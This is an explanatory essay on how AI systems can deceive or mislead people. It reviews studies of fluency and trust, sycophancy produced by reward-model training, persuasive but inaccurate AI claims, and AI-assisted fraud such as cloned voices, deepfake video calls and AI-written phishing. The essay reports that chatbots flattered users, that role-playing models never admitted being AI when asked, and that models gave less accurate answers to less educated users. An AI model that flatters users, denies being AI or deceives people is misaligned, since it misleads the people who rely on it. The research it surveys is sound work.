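Suppose a stranger has a 50% chance of being right about a tax rule. If 80% of people who are right about the rule can explain it fluently, but only 20% of people who are wrong can, a fluent explanation multiplies the odds that the stranger is right by four, which raises the chance from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the answer comes from a language model that is also right half the time but writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Its fluency doesn't change the odds, so a reader who treats it like a person's fluency will be 80% confident when 50% is justified.

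These numbers are only illustrative. Chatbots are right far more than half the time on many subjects, which can be a good reason to believe them. But if their wrong answers read as well as their right ones, readers can't tell which are wrong from the quality of the prose. Developers could restore some of the lost information by training a system to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

### Maynard's hypothesis

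Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, thinks this mismatch may let conversational AI get past people's epistemic vigilance. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026), he calls fluency, helpfulness and the lack of an obvious motive "honest non-signals". The system really has these traits, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. People look for reasons to doubt a speaker, such as hesitation or a motive to lie. If a chatbot gives them few, they go on believing it by default.

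People ignore many signals that take no effort to produce, such as a shop's claim that its coffee is the best in town. Maynard argues that a chatbot's signals are harder to ignore because they seem to have taken effort. A person would have to read a question closely to write a reply that deals with every detail of it, and a chatbot isn't a salesperson working on commission.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that a chatbot has no motive. A chatbot may have no interests of its own, but the company that runs it usually does, as the emotional appeals by companion apps show. Maynard acknowledges this in passing. A customer who thinks nobody stands to gain from a commercial chatbot's advice may be wrong, and then the impression of disinterest is false rather than an honest non-signal.

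Maynard presents his idea as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested. He draws on older research in which people were more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to process, sometimes even when it contradicted what they knew. But some of those studies made statements easy to process by repeating them, and polished writing may not have the same effect. Warnings also reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it.

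Researchers could test the hypothesis by varying how polished an answer is and whether it is correct, and by telling some readers that a person wrote it and others that AI did. If Maynard is right, polish will make people believe AI answers whether or not they are correct, and perhaps more than it does for human answers. He also suggests adding hesitation and hedging to AI answers to see whether people become more careful, and checking whether they miss flattery from AI that they would notice from a person.

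He expects weaker effects when people have been warned, know the subject, face a serious decision or compare several sources. These exceptions are reasonable, but researchers would need to specify them before an experiment. Otherwise they could use the exceptions to explain away almost any result that contradicted the hypothesis. People might also learn to ignore a chatbot's fluency, as they learned to distrust advertising.

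The experiments on empathy and trust described earlier give the hypothesis mixed support. Warmth did little to increase trust in a chatbot, and people felt less heard when they believed AI had written a reply, so they seem to partly discount a machine's warmth. But participants in Wenger and colleagues' study saw more effort in ChatGPT's replies than in human ones even though the replies were honestly labeled, which is the kind of mistake Maynard predicts.

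Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. They use AI more, and they may check less because they are confident they would notice a mistake. For example, a programmer might catch every invented function name but not notice that the assistant has influenced which solutions she considers.

### Automation bias

People trusted machines too much long before chatbots existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, and researchers have documented it for decades in fields such as aviation and medicine. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A pharmacist might dispense the wrong dose because software recommended it, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared.

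People who use a system that is nearly always right understandably stop checking its answers, because they learn that checking wastes their time. The accounts clerk whose phone calls keep confirming genuine requests learns the same thing.

Maynard separates automation bias, in which people fail to verify what a machine tells them, from his own hypothesis that machines set off social responses meant for people. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer may have trusted it as they would an expert, or may just not have bothered to check it.

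In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice when an AI assistant misleads them. Each of the 303 participants used an assistant for three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a job. Most participants used AI often, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The researchers set up the assistant to mislead the user in every task, and afterwards asked participants whether anything in its output had seemed unusual or questionable.

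Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd or answered "unsure", and 2.7% correctly identified what was wrong. More prominent warnings raised the first figure to 20% or 25%, so most people still noticed nothing.

Before the tasks, 97% of participants said they had at least moderate trust in AI to do tasks correctly, and about three-quarters said they often checked its work. Those who said they often checked noticed problems at about the same rate as the others, roughly 8%. One student explained, "I only checked the first few things." That is a reasonable way to check for carelessness, which usually shows up throughout a piece of work, but it doesn't work when an assistant gets almost everything right and misleads on one point.

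The exact percentages are uncertain because Li and colleagues give conflicting figures for the size of each group. They also included no tasks in which the assistant behaved honestly, so we can't tell how often people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. If some of the 8.6% were false alarms, even fewer people caught the deception.

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed problems less often than other users (6.8% compared with 9.6%). This seems to support Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. People with postgraduate degrees also noticed problems less often than people without them (4.6% compared with 10.7%), and this difference is less likely to be chance. Age may explain it, though, because people with postgraduate degrees were probably older on average,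 and participants aged 35 or over also noticed problems less often.

### When a wrong answer comes with reasons

A careful user might ask a chatbot to explain its answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's beliefs when the answer is wrong (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, 2025). They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict on each headline, and participants could change their rating. About half saw only the verdict, such as "This is true", and the rest also saw an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of correct and incorrect verdicts.

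One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The misleading explanation said that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. Details like these suggest that someone looked into the story, because a person would have had to research them or work to invent them. A language model generates such details as easily as any other text.

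A wrong verdict from the system, with no explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so about 70% of the combined effect came from the verdict. The verdict's effect looks like automation bias, and the explanation's contribution is closer to what Maynard describes.

Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that an honest verdict often matches what the reader already thinks, leaving little to change, while a wrong verdict more often contradicts it. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and it doesn't show that falsehoods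 are more convincing than truths.

Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected. But people found explanations less convincing when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict, so they were paying some attention to the argument. Readers can catch some bad explanations by asking whether the reasons lead to the conclusion, but this won't catch a false reason that would support the conclusion if it were true.

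The explanations came from GPT-3, which is now several years old, and the researchers selected the better ones. The results therefore show the effect of curated misleading explanations rather than of a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Current models write more convincing explanations but make fewer errors.

An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested trivia, with 1,192 participants in all. One of its printed examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders are in fact orange. If participants saw the item in this form, anyone who believed the explanation labeled deceptive learned something true. The results for news headlines don't depend on this item.

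### How training can reward agreement

Claude's apology to Mishra looks like sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. One cause is the way developers train chatbots. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

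Even a slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equally good answers 55 times out of 100. A chatbot that learned to maximise the resulting score would agree with users whenever it could, not just 55% of the time, because agreement always scores a little higher. Real training is less extreme because accuracy also affects the score and developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour.

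Maynard cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A company could therefore end up with a flattering chatbot even if no one there wanted one. The lack of intent also makes the flattery harder to detect, because people who distrust flattery usually look for what the flatterer hopes to gain, such as a promotion or a loan, and the chatbot has nothing like that to gain.

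### What agreement does to people's judgement

Flattery is hardest to check when people ask about their own lives, because there may be no fact to look up. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice, according to survey results that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their own research, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions and how this endorsement affected people.

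On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

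The Reddit figure is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the models had to choose between two verdicts on these posts, so random guessing would also have favored the poster about half the time. The result shows that models often disagreed with Reddit, but we would also need to know how they treated posters whom the forum had supported to tell whether they were flattering the poster or just judging badly. The comparison on general advice is more useful because people and models responded to the same requests.

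The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

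After eight exchanges, participants who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. One possible reason participants were less willing to make amends is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

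Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more. In the conversations about real conflicts, they rated its competence and reliability 8% higher and its moral qualities 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. The questions about moral qualities, such as integrity and goodwill, come closer to measuring trust in Baier's sense than the questions about accuracy in the earlier chatbot experiments.

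People described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they described the critical one that way. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, participants who thought their adviser was more objective were also more affected by its flattery. Maynard suggested testing whether flattery from AI has more influence than the same flattery from a person. In this experiment, whether participants believed the reply came from a person or from AI made no significant difference. Flattering machines may be dangerous more because they can flatter anyone at any hour than because people are especially weak against them.

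The experiment with real conflicts had no neutral chatbot, which is its main limitation. One version approved of whatever the participant had done and the other disapproved, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. A participant could also have good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned her after a few messages. And nobody established who was at fault in the conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone.

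Whether sycophancy counts as deception depends on the definition. It fits Park and colleagues' definition if a system trained to please regularly leaves people with false beliefs about themselves. The traditional definition requires that someone intended those beliefs. Users can also be misled about where a verdict came from. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to miss her sister's wedding, and it says she was. She takes this as an outside opinion. If the chatbot would also have told her sister that she was right to be angry, its answer is not evidence of who was at fault, even if the woman was right. She could check this by describing the quarrel from her sister's side in a new conversation.

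### Persuasion and deception

A chatbot can change someone's mind without deceiving them. Suppose one persuades a man to have his blood pressure checked by explaining, correctly, that high blood pressure often has no symptoms. However skilfully it makes the case, it has given him a good reason for his new belief and has not deceived him. If it invented a statistic to persuade him, it would be deceiving him about the evidence, even though the advice was good. It could also mislead him with true statements, which is called paltering, for example by describing a drug's three successful trials and leaving out the five that failed.

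Experiments on persuasion usually measure how far people's opinions move, which doesn't distinguish these cases. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) also measured the accuracy of the claims used to persuade people. In the study, 19 language models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

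Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more so. These methods increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. They worked largely by getting models to give more information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

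This doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of good ones and start making them up, while listeners may be persuaded by the quantity. That would fit the costly-signal idea, since a human opponent who could cite twenty relevant facts from memory would probably know the subject well. People in a live conversation also have little time to check twenty claims, so a few false ones can easily go unnoticed.

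Mercier's evidence that people are hard to persuade may still hold for slogans and advertisements, but unlike them, a chatbot can respond to each objection a person raises. People who change their minds after hearing good answers to their objections are behaving sensibly, provided the answers are true.

### When AI corrects false beliefs

The same abilities can help people drop false beliefs. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, correct verdicts from the AI system raised belief in true headlines and lowered belief in false ones, with or without an explanation. People who rely on an accurate system can become better informed, even if they trust it for poor reasons such as its fluency.

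Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provide stronger evidence in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and found that more than 99% were true.

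After the 20% reduction in belief, many participants still believed their theory to some degree. But people hold such beliefs firmly, and specific, accurate counterarguments weakened them, so the result is hard to explain as deception. The chatbot also disagreed with people about something that mattered to them, which shows that a chatbot need not be sycophantic.

The chatbot disagreed with people's theories because the researchers had instructed it to. Without that instruction, it might have agreed with some of the same people, and if told to do the opposite, it could have defended their theories just as patiently and in as much detail. Users normally can't see a chatbot's instructions, so they would have to check its claims to know which kind they were talking to.

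## How fraudsters use AI to imitate people their victims trust

Fraudsters give chatbots instructions too. They also use AI to copy voices and change faces on video calls, usually to pass as someone the victim has a reason to believe. They might imitate a grandson, whose grandmother trusts him because she has known him all his life, or a finance director, whose job allows her to tell staff to make a payment. In a romance scam there may be nobody to imitate, so the fraudster invents a person and relies on the victim's hope of love or friendship.

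Most of these frauds also rush the victim at some point. Phoning a relative to check a story takes little time, but to a grandmother who thinks her grandson is about to spend the night in a cell, the call seems like a dangerous delay. In advice printed in the Columbus Banner Press, the FBI tells people to "Take a Beat" before handing over money.

Authority may matter even more than urgency. Much of the evidence comes from phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Organisations often test their own staff with harmless imitations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes research by Williams, Hinds and Joinson, who analysed nine such tests on about 62,000 employees of a British public organisation. Employees clicked more often when an email used authority or urgency, and authority had the stronger effect.

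### A relative in trouble

Suppose a stranger phones Ruth using a copy of her grandson Daniel's voice. The caller is crying. He says he has crashed a rental car and needs $9,000 for bail, and he begs her not to tell his parents. Because Ruth believes the caller is Daniel, she also believes that Daniel is in trouble.

The voice convinces her, as most clones convinced the listeners in Barrington's experiment. The crying would explain anything that sounded wrong. The caller asks her to keep the call secret because she could expose the fraud by hanging up and ringing Daniel on the number she already has, or by ringing his parents.

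Fraudsters were phoning grandparents and pretending to be their grandchildren before voice cloning existed. A bad line, a sobbing voice and the grandparent's fear could make the call convincing. So when a victim says the caller sounded exactly like her grandson, she may be right, but her account doesn't prove that anyone cloned his voice.

### An executive on a video call

Companies lose much larger sums to fraudsters who pose as an executive or a supplier and ask an employee to send money. The FBI calls this business email compromise. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 24,768 cases with losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per case.

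The best-known case involving AI happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Hong Kong police, an employee received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call and saw and heard deepfakes, or AI-made imitations, of the officer and several colleagues. The employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

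The employee falsely believed that colleagues were on the call and that the company wanted the payments. Several familiar people agreeing with each other would normally be strong evidence, but here one group of fraudsters controlled them all. The employee had doubted the message, and joining the call probably felt like a way to check it, but the fraudsters had arranged the call too. Phoning the officer on a number from the company directory would have exposed the fraud. A rule that someone who wasn't on the call must approve large transfers might also have exposed it.

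### A partner with an investment tip

In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends or courts someone online, then steers them towards a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside such operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, and most of those had survived human trafficking. One insider had posed as a successful woman in her thirties, partly so that men wouldn't think she was after their money.

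Victims come to believe that this person exists, cares about them and has made money from the investment. Weeks of attentive messages make the affection believable, as Martin's late-night replies did for Anna. A brief video call with a swapped face can convince them that the person is real. The investment website then shows profits, and victims can often withdraw a little money early on. Like the Arup call, the withdrawal seems to confirm the story, but the fraudsters control it.

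Meeting the person would expose most of these scams. Victims could also look up the investment company with a financial regulator before paying, or describe the arrangement to a friend who isn't emotionally involved. They usually have time for these checks. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* quotes a description of British romance fraud as manipulation "over months and even years". But victims may not notice anything wrong until they try to withdraw their money and the website requires them to pay taxes or fees first.

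### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers have tested AI on spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to one person or a small group, by sending people harmless links and counting how many click. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion guidelines.

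Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, and found that the difference between AI and human experts had disappeared. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they report that fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients. Emails produced by an AI system with a person's help got 56%, and an ordinary scam email got 12%.

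Each group had only about 25 people, so the true figure for any of the tailored emails could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI system researched each person and wrote to them individually. Participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

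*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 people at one university, run as part of its security training. Recipients were sent training materials a week before the emails started.

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a human | 4.1% |
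| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |

Humans were still better at personalising emails, although only 99 people received the human-written ones and the AI system used fairly small models that anyone can run privately. But writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, while the automated ones cost about three cents each.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates its effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with public information about them online. In much smaller groups of such people who received the generic AI email, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked. Compared with those rates, personalisation raised clicks by roughly a third to four-fifths.

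Among people who received personalised AI emails, those with the most personal information publicly available clicked about half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails, while a short profile gave them one or two concrete facts to use. People with large public profiles may also receive more unwanted email and be warier of it.

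Pressure may not be essential if a message seems relevant. People who answered a survey after clicking on a personalised AI email said they had felt little pressure, though only 19 people completed the survey across all the groups. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), seven of the ten emails that participants rated most suspicious were only weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten they rated least suspicious.

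All of these experiments measure clicks or impressions, and someone who clicks may still stop before entering a password. Software could also catch some of the emails before anyone clicks, but the evidence on this is mixed. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 20 would still have about a 40% chance of flagging none of them. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 test emails.

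### A week with an AI friend

A romance scam depends on a long conversation, so we can learn little about it from clicks on a single email. Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to exchange text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI system. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and all conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

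46% did so for the AI partner and 18% for the human, which works out at ten people and four people. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the volunteer said afterwards.

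The result is striking but uncertain. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, and the two partners recommended different kinds of app, which could account for some of the difference. The human partners were doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and many work under threat of violence. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

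After learning that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 picked it out. Gressel and colleagues suspect that hindsight helped them, and knowing that one of the two was a machine also made the question easier. Asking the partner directly wouldn't have helped. The researchers put questions such as "Are you a bot?" to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic playing the same role, and none ever disclosed that it was AI.

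Real scam operations don't seem to be fully automated yet. All 34 insiders who discussed AI from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, and senior staff took over to extract the money.

### What the loss figures leave out

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses, a rise of about 25%. The two totals cover different offences and partly overlapping reports, so they can't be added together.

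UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, reported that people and businesses in Britain lost £576 million in 2025 to frauds in which victims sent the money themselves. Investment fraud losses rose 40% to £221.5 million and romance fraud losses rose 23% to £39.2 million. But losses to criminals posing as a bank, the police or another organisation fell 12%, even though imitation had become easier. Better tools for fraudsters don't always lead to larger losses, perhaps because banks and customers also adapt.

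None of these totals measures how much of the fraud involved AI. The FBI first tried to count this in 2025 and found 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The imitations described above account for much less. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts losses to scammers posing as relatives in distress at just over $5 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports $19 million for romance scams and just over $30 million for business email compromise, slightly more than Arup lost in one case.

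The true figures are probably higher, as the FBI acknowledges. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and they won't notice a good imitation. Someone who lost money to a worker using ChatGPT would most likely report an ordinary romance scam. Victims could also report AI when the fraudster didn't use it, if they assume that a convincing voice must have been cloned or mention AI because the fake investment was advertised as using it.

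Many victims never report anything. An FTC official says reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates the true loss from online crime at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, and so is the group's estimate for cryptocurrency. The group seems to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same factor. If so, its AI figure adds no new evidence about how often fraudsters use AI.

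### Who falls victim

People often picture fraud victims as old, lonely and too trusting. The FBI's figures for all internet crime in 2025 partly support the idea that victims are old. The last column shows losses divided by complaints.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
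| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,300 |

People over 60 made about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, which is close to their share of the American population. Their losses stand out much more. Older people tend to have more savings, and a few very large losses pull up the average. In 2024, losses of $100,000 or more made up 68% of the money that people over 60 told the FTC they had lost, according to Quartz (2026). Unless older people are less likely to report fraud, their share of the complaints suggests that they don't lose more simply because they are easier to fool.

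AI doesn't seem to have changed older people's share of fraud losses much. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts their losses to AI-related fraud at $352 million, or 39% of the total, compared with 37% of all fraud losses. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one.

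Some frauds mainly affect young people. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reports that most romance fraud reports in Britain came from men in their twenties, although women tended to lose more money. The FBI received 22,061 complaints from people in their twenties about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, compared with 6,121 from people over 60. Many of these cases begin when the victim thinks someone their own age is interested in them.

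Scammers themselves provide better evidence that loneliness matters. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they screened people early on for money, loneliness, eagerness to talk and lack of scepticism, and dropped the rest. This screening would make victims lonelier and richer than average even if loneliness didn't affect their judgement. But it does show that scammers think lonely targets are worth more of their time.

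Gullibility explains less about who gets deceived than it seems to. The Arup employee was suspicious, Czybik and colleagues' recipients had just received security training, and most of the volunteers who befriended a machine had university degrees. A message often succeeds because it fits the victim's circumstances when it arrives. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also describes an experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration.

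That experiment didn't measure stress, and students might have clicked just because the subject concerned them. But a fraudster who sends thousands of messages doesn't need to know who is under pressure, because some will reach people at a bad moment by chance. A fake delivery notice, for example, is more convincing to someone waiting for a parcel than to someone who has ordered nothing.

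## How deception by machines differs from deception by people

At least six features might distinguish deception by machines from deception by people: machines deceive at little expense, feel no shame, have nothing of their own at stake, adapt to each person, repeat one error in millions of conversations, and leave it unclear who is to blame. The last three have human precedents. Con artists studied their victims and advertisers reached millions of strangers long before either had AI, and companies have misled customers without any one employee feeling responsible.

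### What an attempt costs

An attempt to deceive someone for money pays when

s × G > c

Here, s is the share of attempts that succeed, G is the average gain from a success, and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a romance scammer takes $4,000 from each person who believes the story. The table uses invented numbers to compare a paid worker with a language model.

| | Human-run conversation | Automated conversation |
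|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $200 | $2 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 5% | 0.05% |
| Success rate with people picked at random | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average result with people picked at random | $160 loss | $18 profit |

The model in this example is only half as persuasive as the worker, but it makes a profit because it costs a hundredth as much. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed screened people early and dropped the unpromising ones. This saves money when each conversation costs $200, but there is little reason to do it when each costs $2.

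A real model might be no less persuasive. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers trusted their AI partner more than their human one, although both followed the same instructions.

Spammers have sent messages for almost nothing for decades, but a spam email can't answer questions. A con artist can answer questions, but only from a few people at a time. An automated system can answer questions from many people at once, and each conversation costs almost as little as sending spam.

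Automation doesn't cut every cost, because a fraudster still has to receive the money, often through accounts in other people's names. If that costs $1,000 per successful fraud, an automated conversation must succeed about 0.07% of the time to break even, instead of 0.05%, which hardly matters. A shortage of usable accounts would matter more, because it would limit how many victims he could collect money from. His success rate would also fall if ten rival operations wrote to the same widower.

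Attempts at deception that take little effort also affect people who never fall for one, because they lower the share of messages that are honest. Suppose a woman gets 100 messages a month from strangers, and 95 are honest. If fraudsters send her ten times as many messages while honest strangers send the same number, 95 of 145 are honest, or about 66%. If fraudsters send twenty times as many, the honest share drops to 49%.

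By Bond and DePaulo's figures, believing every message is more accurate than judging each one only if more than about 55% are honest. If 49% are honest, she would do better to judge each message, but she would still be right only about 54% of the time. She would also have to check more often. At first, a $5 check was worthwhile only if a lie would cost her more than $100, but when 66% of messages are honest, it is worthwhile if a lie would cost her more than about $15.

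This calculation assumes that honest people send no more messages than before, although they can use AI to write too. It also leaves out spam filters, and it applies only where strangers can reach her. She can trust phone calls from her sister as much as before, unless someone clones her sister's voice.

### Shame, reputation and punishment

Lying can take time, and it can also make a person feel ashamed. Discover Magazine's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they did this alone, 95% reported honestly, though nobody could have caught them individually. They found it easier to cheat with an AI system's help, perhaps because asking software for a good result didn't make them feel ashamed the way typing a false number would.

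Some con artists seem to feel no shame either. A company can't feel shame, but its employees can, and they can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Gressel and colleagues learned how scam operations work partly because those operations needed so many workers, who later described them. A fully automated operation of the same size would need far fewer people, so fewer could object or testify.

Courts can punish the people who run a deceptive bot, just as they can punish a company's directors, but they often can't reach fraudsters in other countries, whatever tools those fraudsters use. A bad reputation is easier to escape with software, because an operator can replace a distrusted bot with one that has a new name and voice. If a con artist works in person under a new name, people can still recognize his face.

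*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) suggests reputation models, which combine a user's own experience of a system with other people's reports. These would work only if an operator couldn't erase a bad record by renaming the system.

The lack of shame can also reduce lying. Many people lie out of greed, fear of losing a job or embarrassment about a mistake. Software feels no embarrassment and doesn't need an income, so a developer who trained a system to be honest could end up with one that lies less than a salesman on commission.

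### Nothing of its own at stake

Passengers trust a pilot partly because she is on the same plane. Similarly, a man who lies to his neighbours also needs them to tell him the truth, and he knows what it is like to be cheated himself.

A con artist can avoid some of the consequences of deceiving people by moving to another town, and a company can't be physically hurt, though it can lose customers. A chatbot is a more extreme case. It has no savings to lose, and as far as anyone can establish, it loses nothing else when its advice fails.

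The difference between machines and people matters most when a speaker's own risk is evidence of sincerity. A client can ask a broker whether he has put his own money into a fund, and can sometimes see proof. The broker's investment is a costly signal that he believes in the fund. A chatbot has no money of its own to risk, so a careful customer has to find out what its owner would lose if the advice were wrong. For example, a company that promises a refund for its assistant's wrong advice is risking its own money.

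### Tailoring and repetition

A good con artist adapts to each victim, and advertisers adapt to groups. AI can adapt to each of a million people, but this may help less than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion less than training and instructions did. Czybik and colleagues' models wrote vaguer emails when they had more personal details.

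A system can also treat people differently without anyone planning it. *AI Deception* cites research in which language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. The people least able to spot errors may therefore get more of them, even if no one targeted them the way a con artist might target people he expects not to check.

When many people rely on one AI system, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose three tax advisers are each wrong about a rule 10% of the time, and a client follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three instead ask the same model, which is also wrong 10% of the time, and pass on its answer, the client is misled 10% of the time, and their agreement makes her more confident.

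Companies have long repeated errors on a large scale, as when a bank gives every branch the same misleading script or a drug company prints the wrong dose on a million leaflets. Because the leaflets are identical, a pharmacist who spots the mistake can warn everyone else. But when a chatbot repeats an error, each user sees it in private and in different words, so they may not realise that others have received it too.

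Repetition also makes deception easier to investigate in machines than in people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and count the false answers. A developer who finds the fault may then be able to correct it for every user at once, whereas dishonest salesmen would have to be corrected individually.

### Who is the deceiver?

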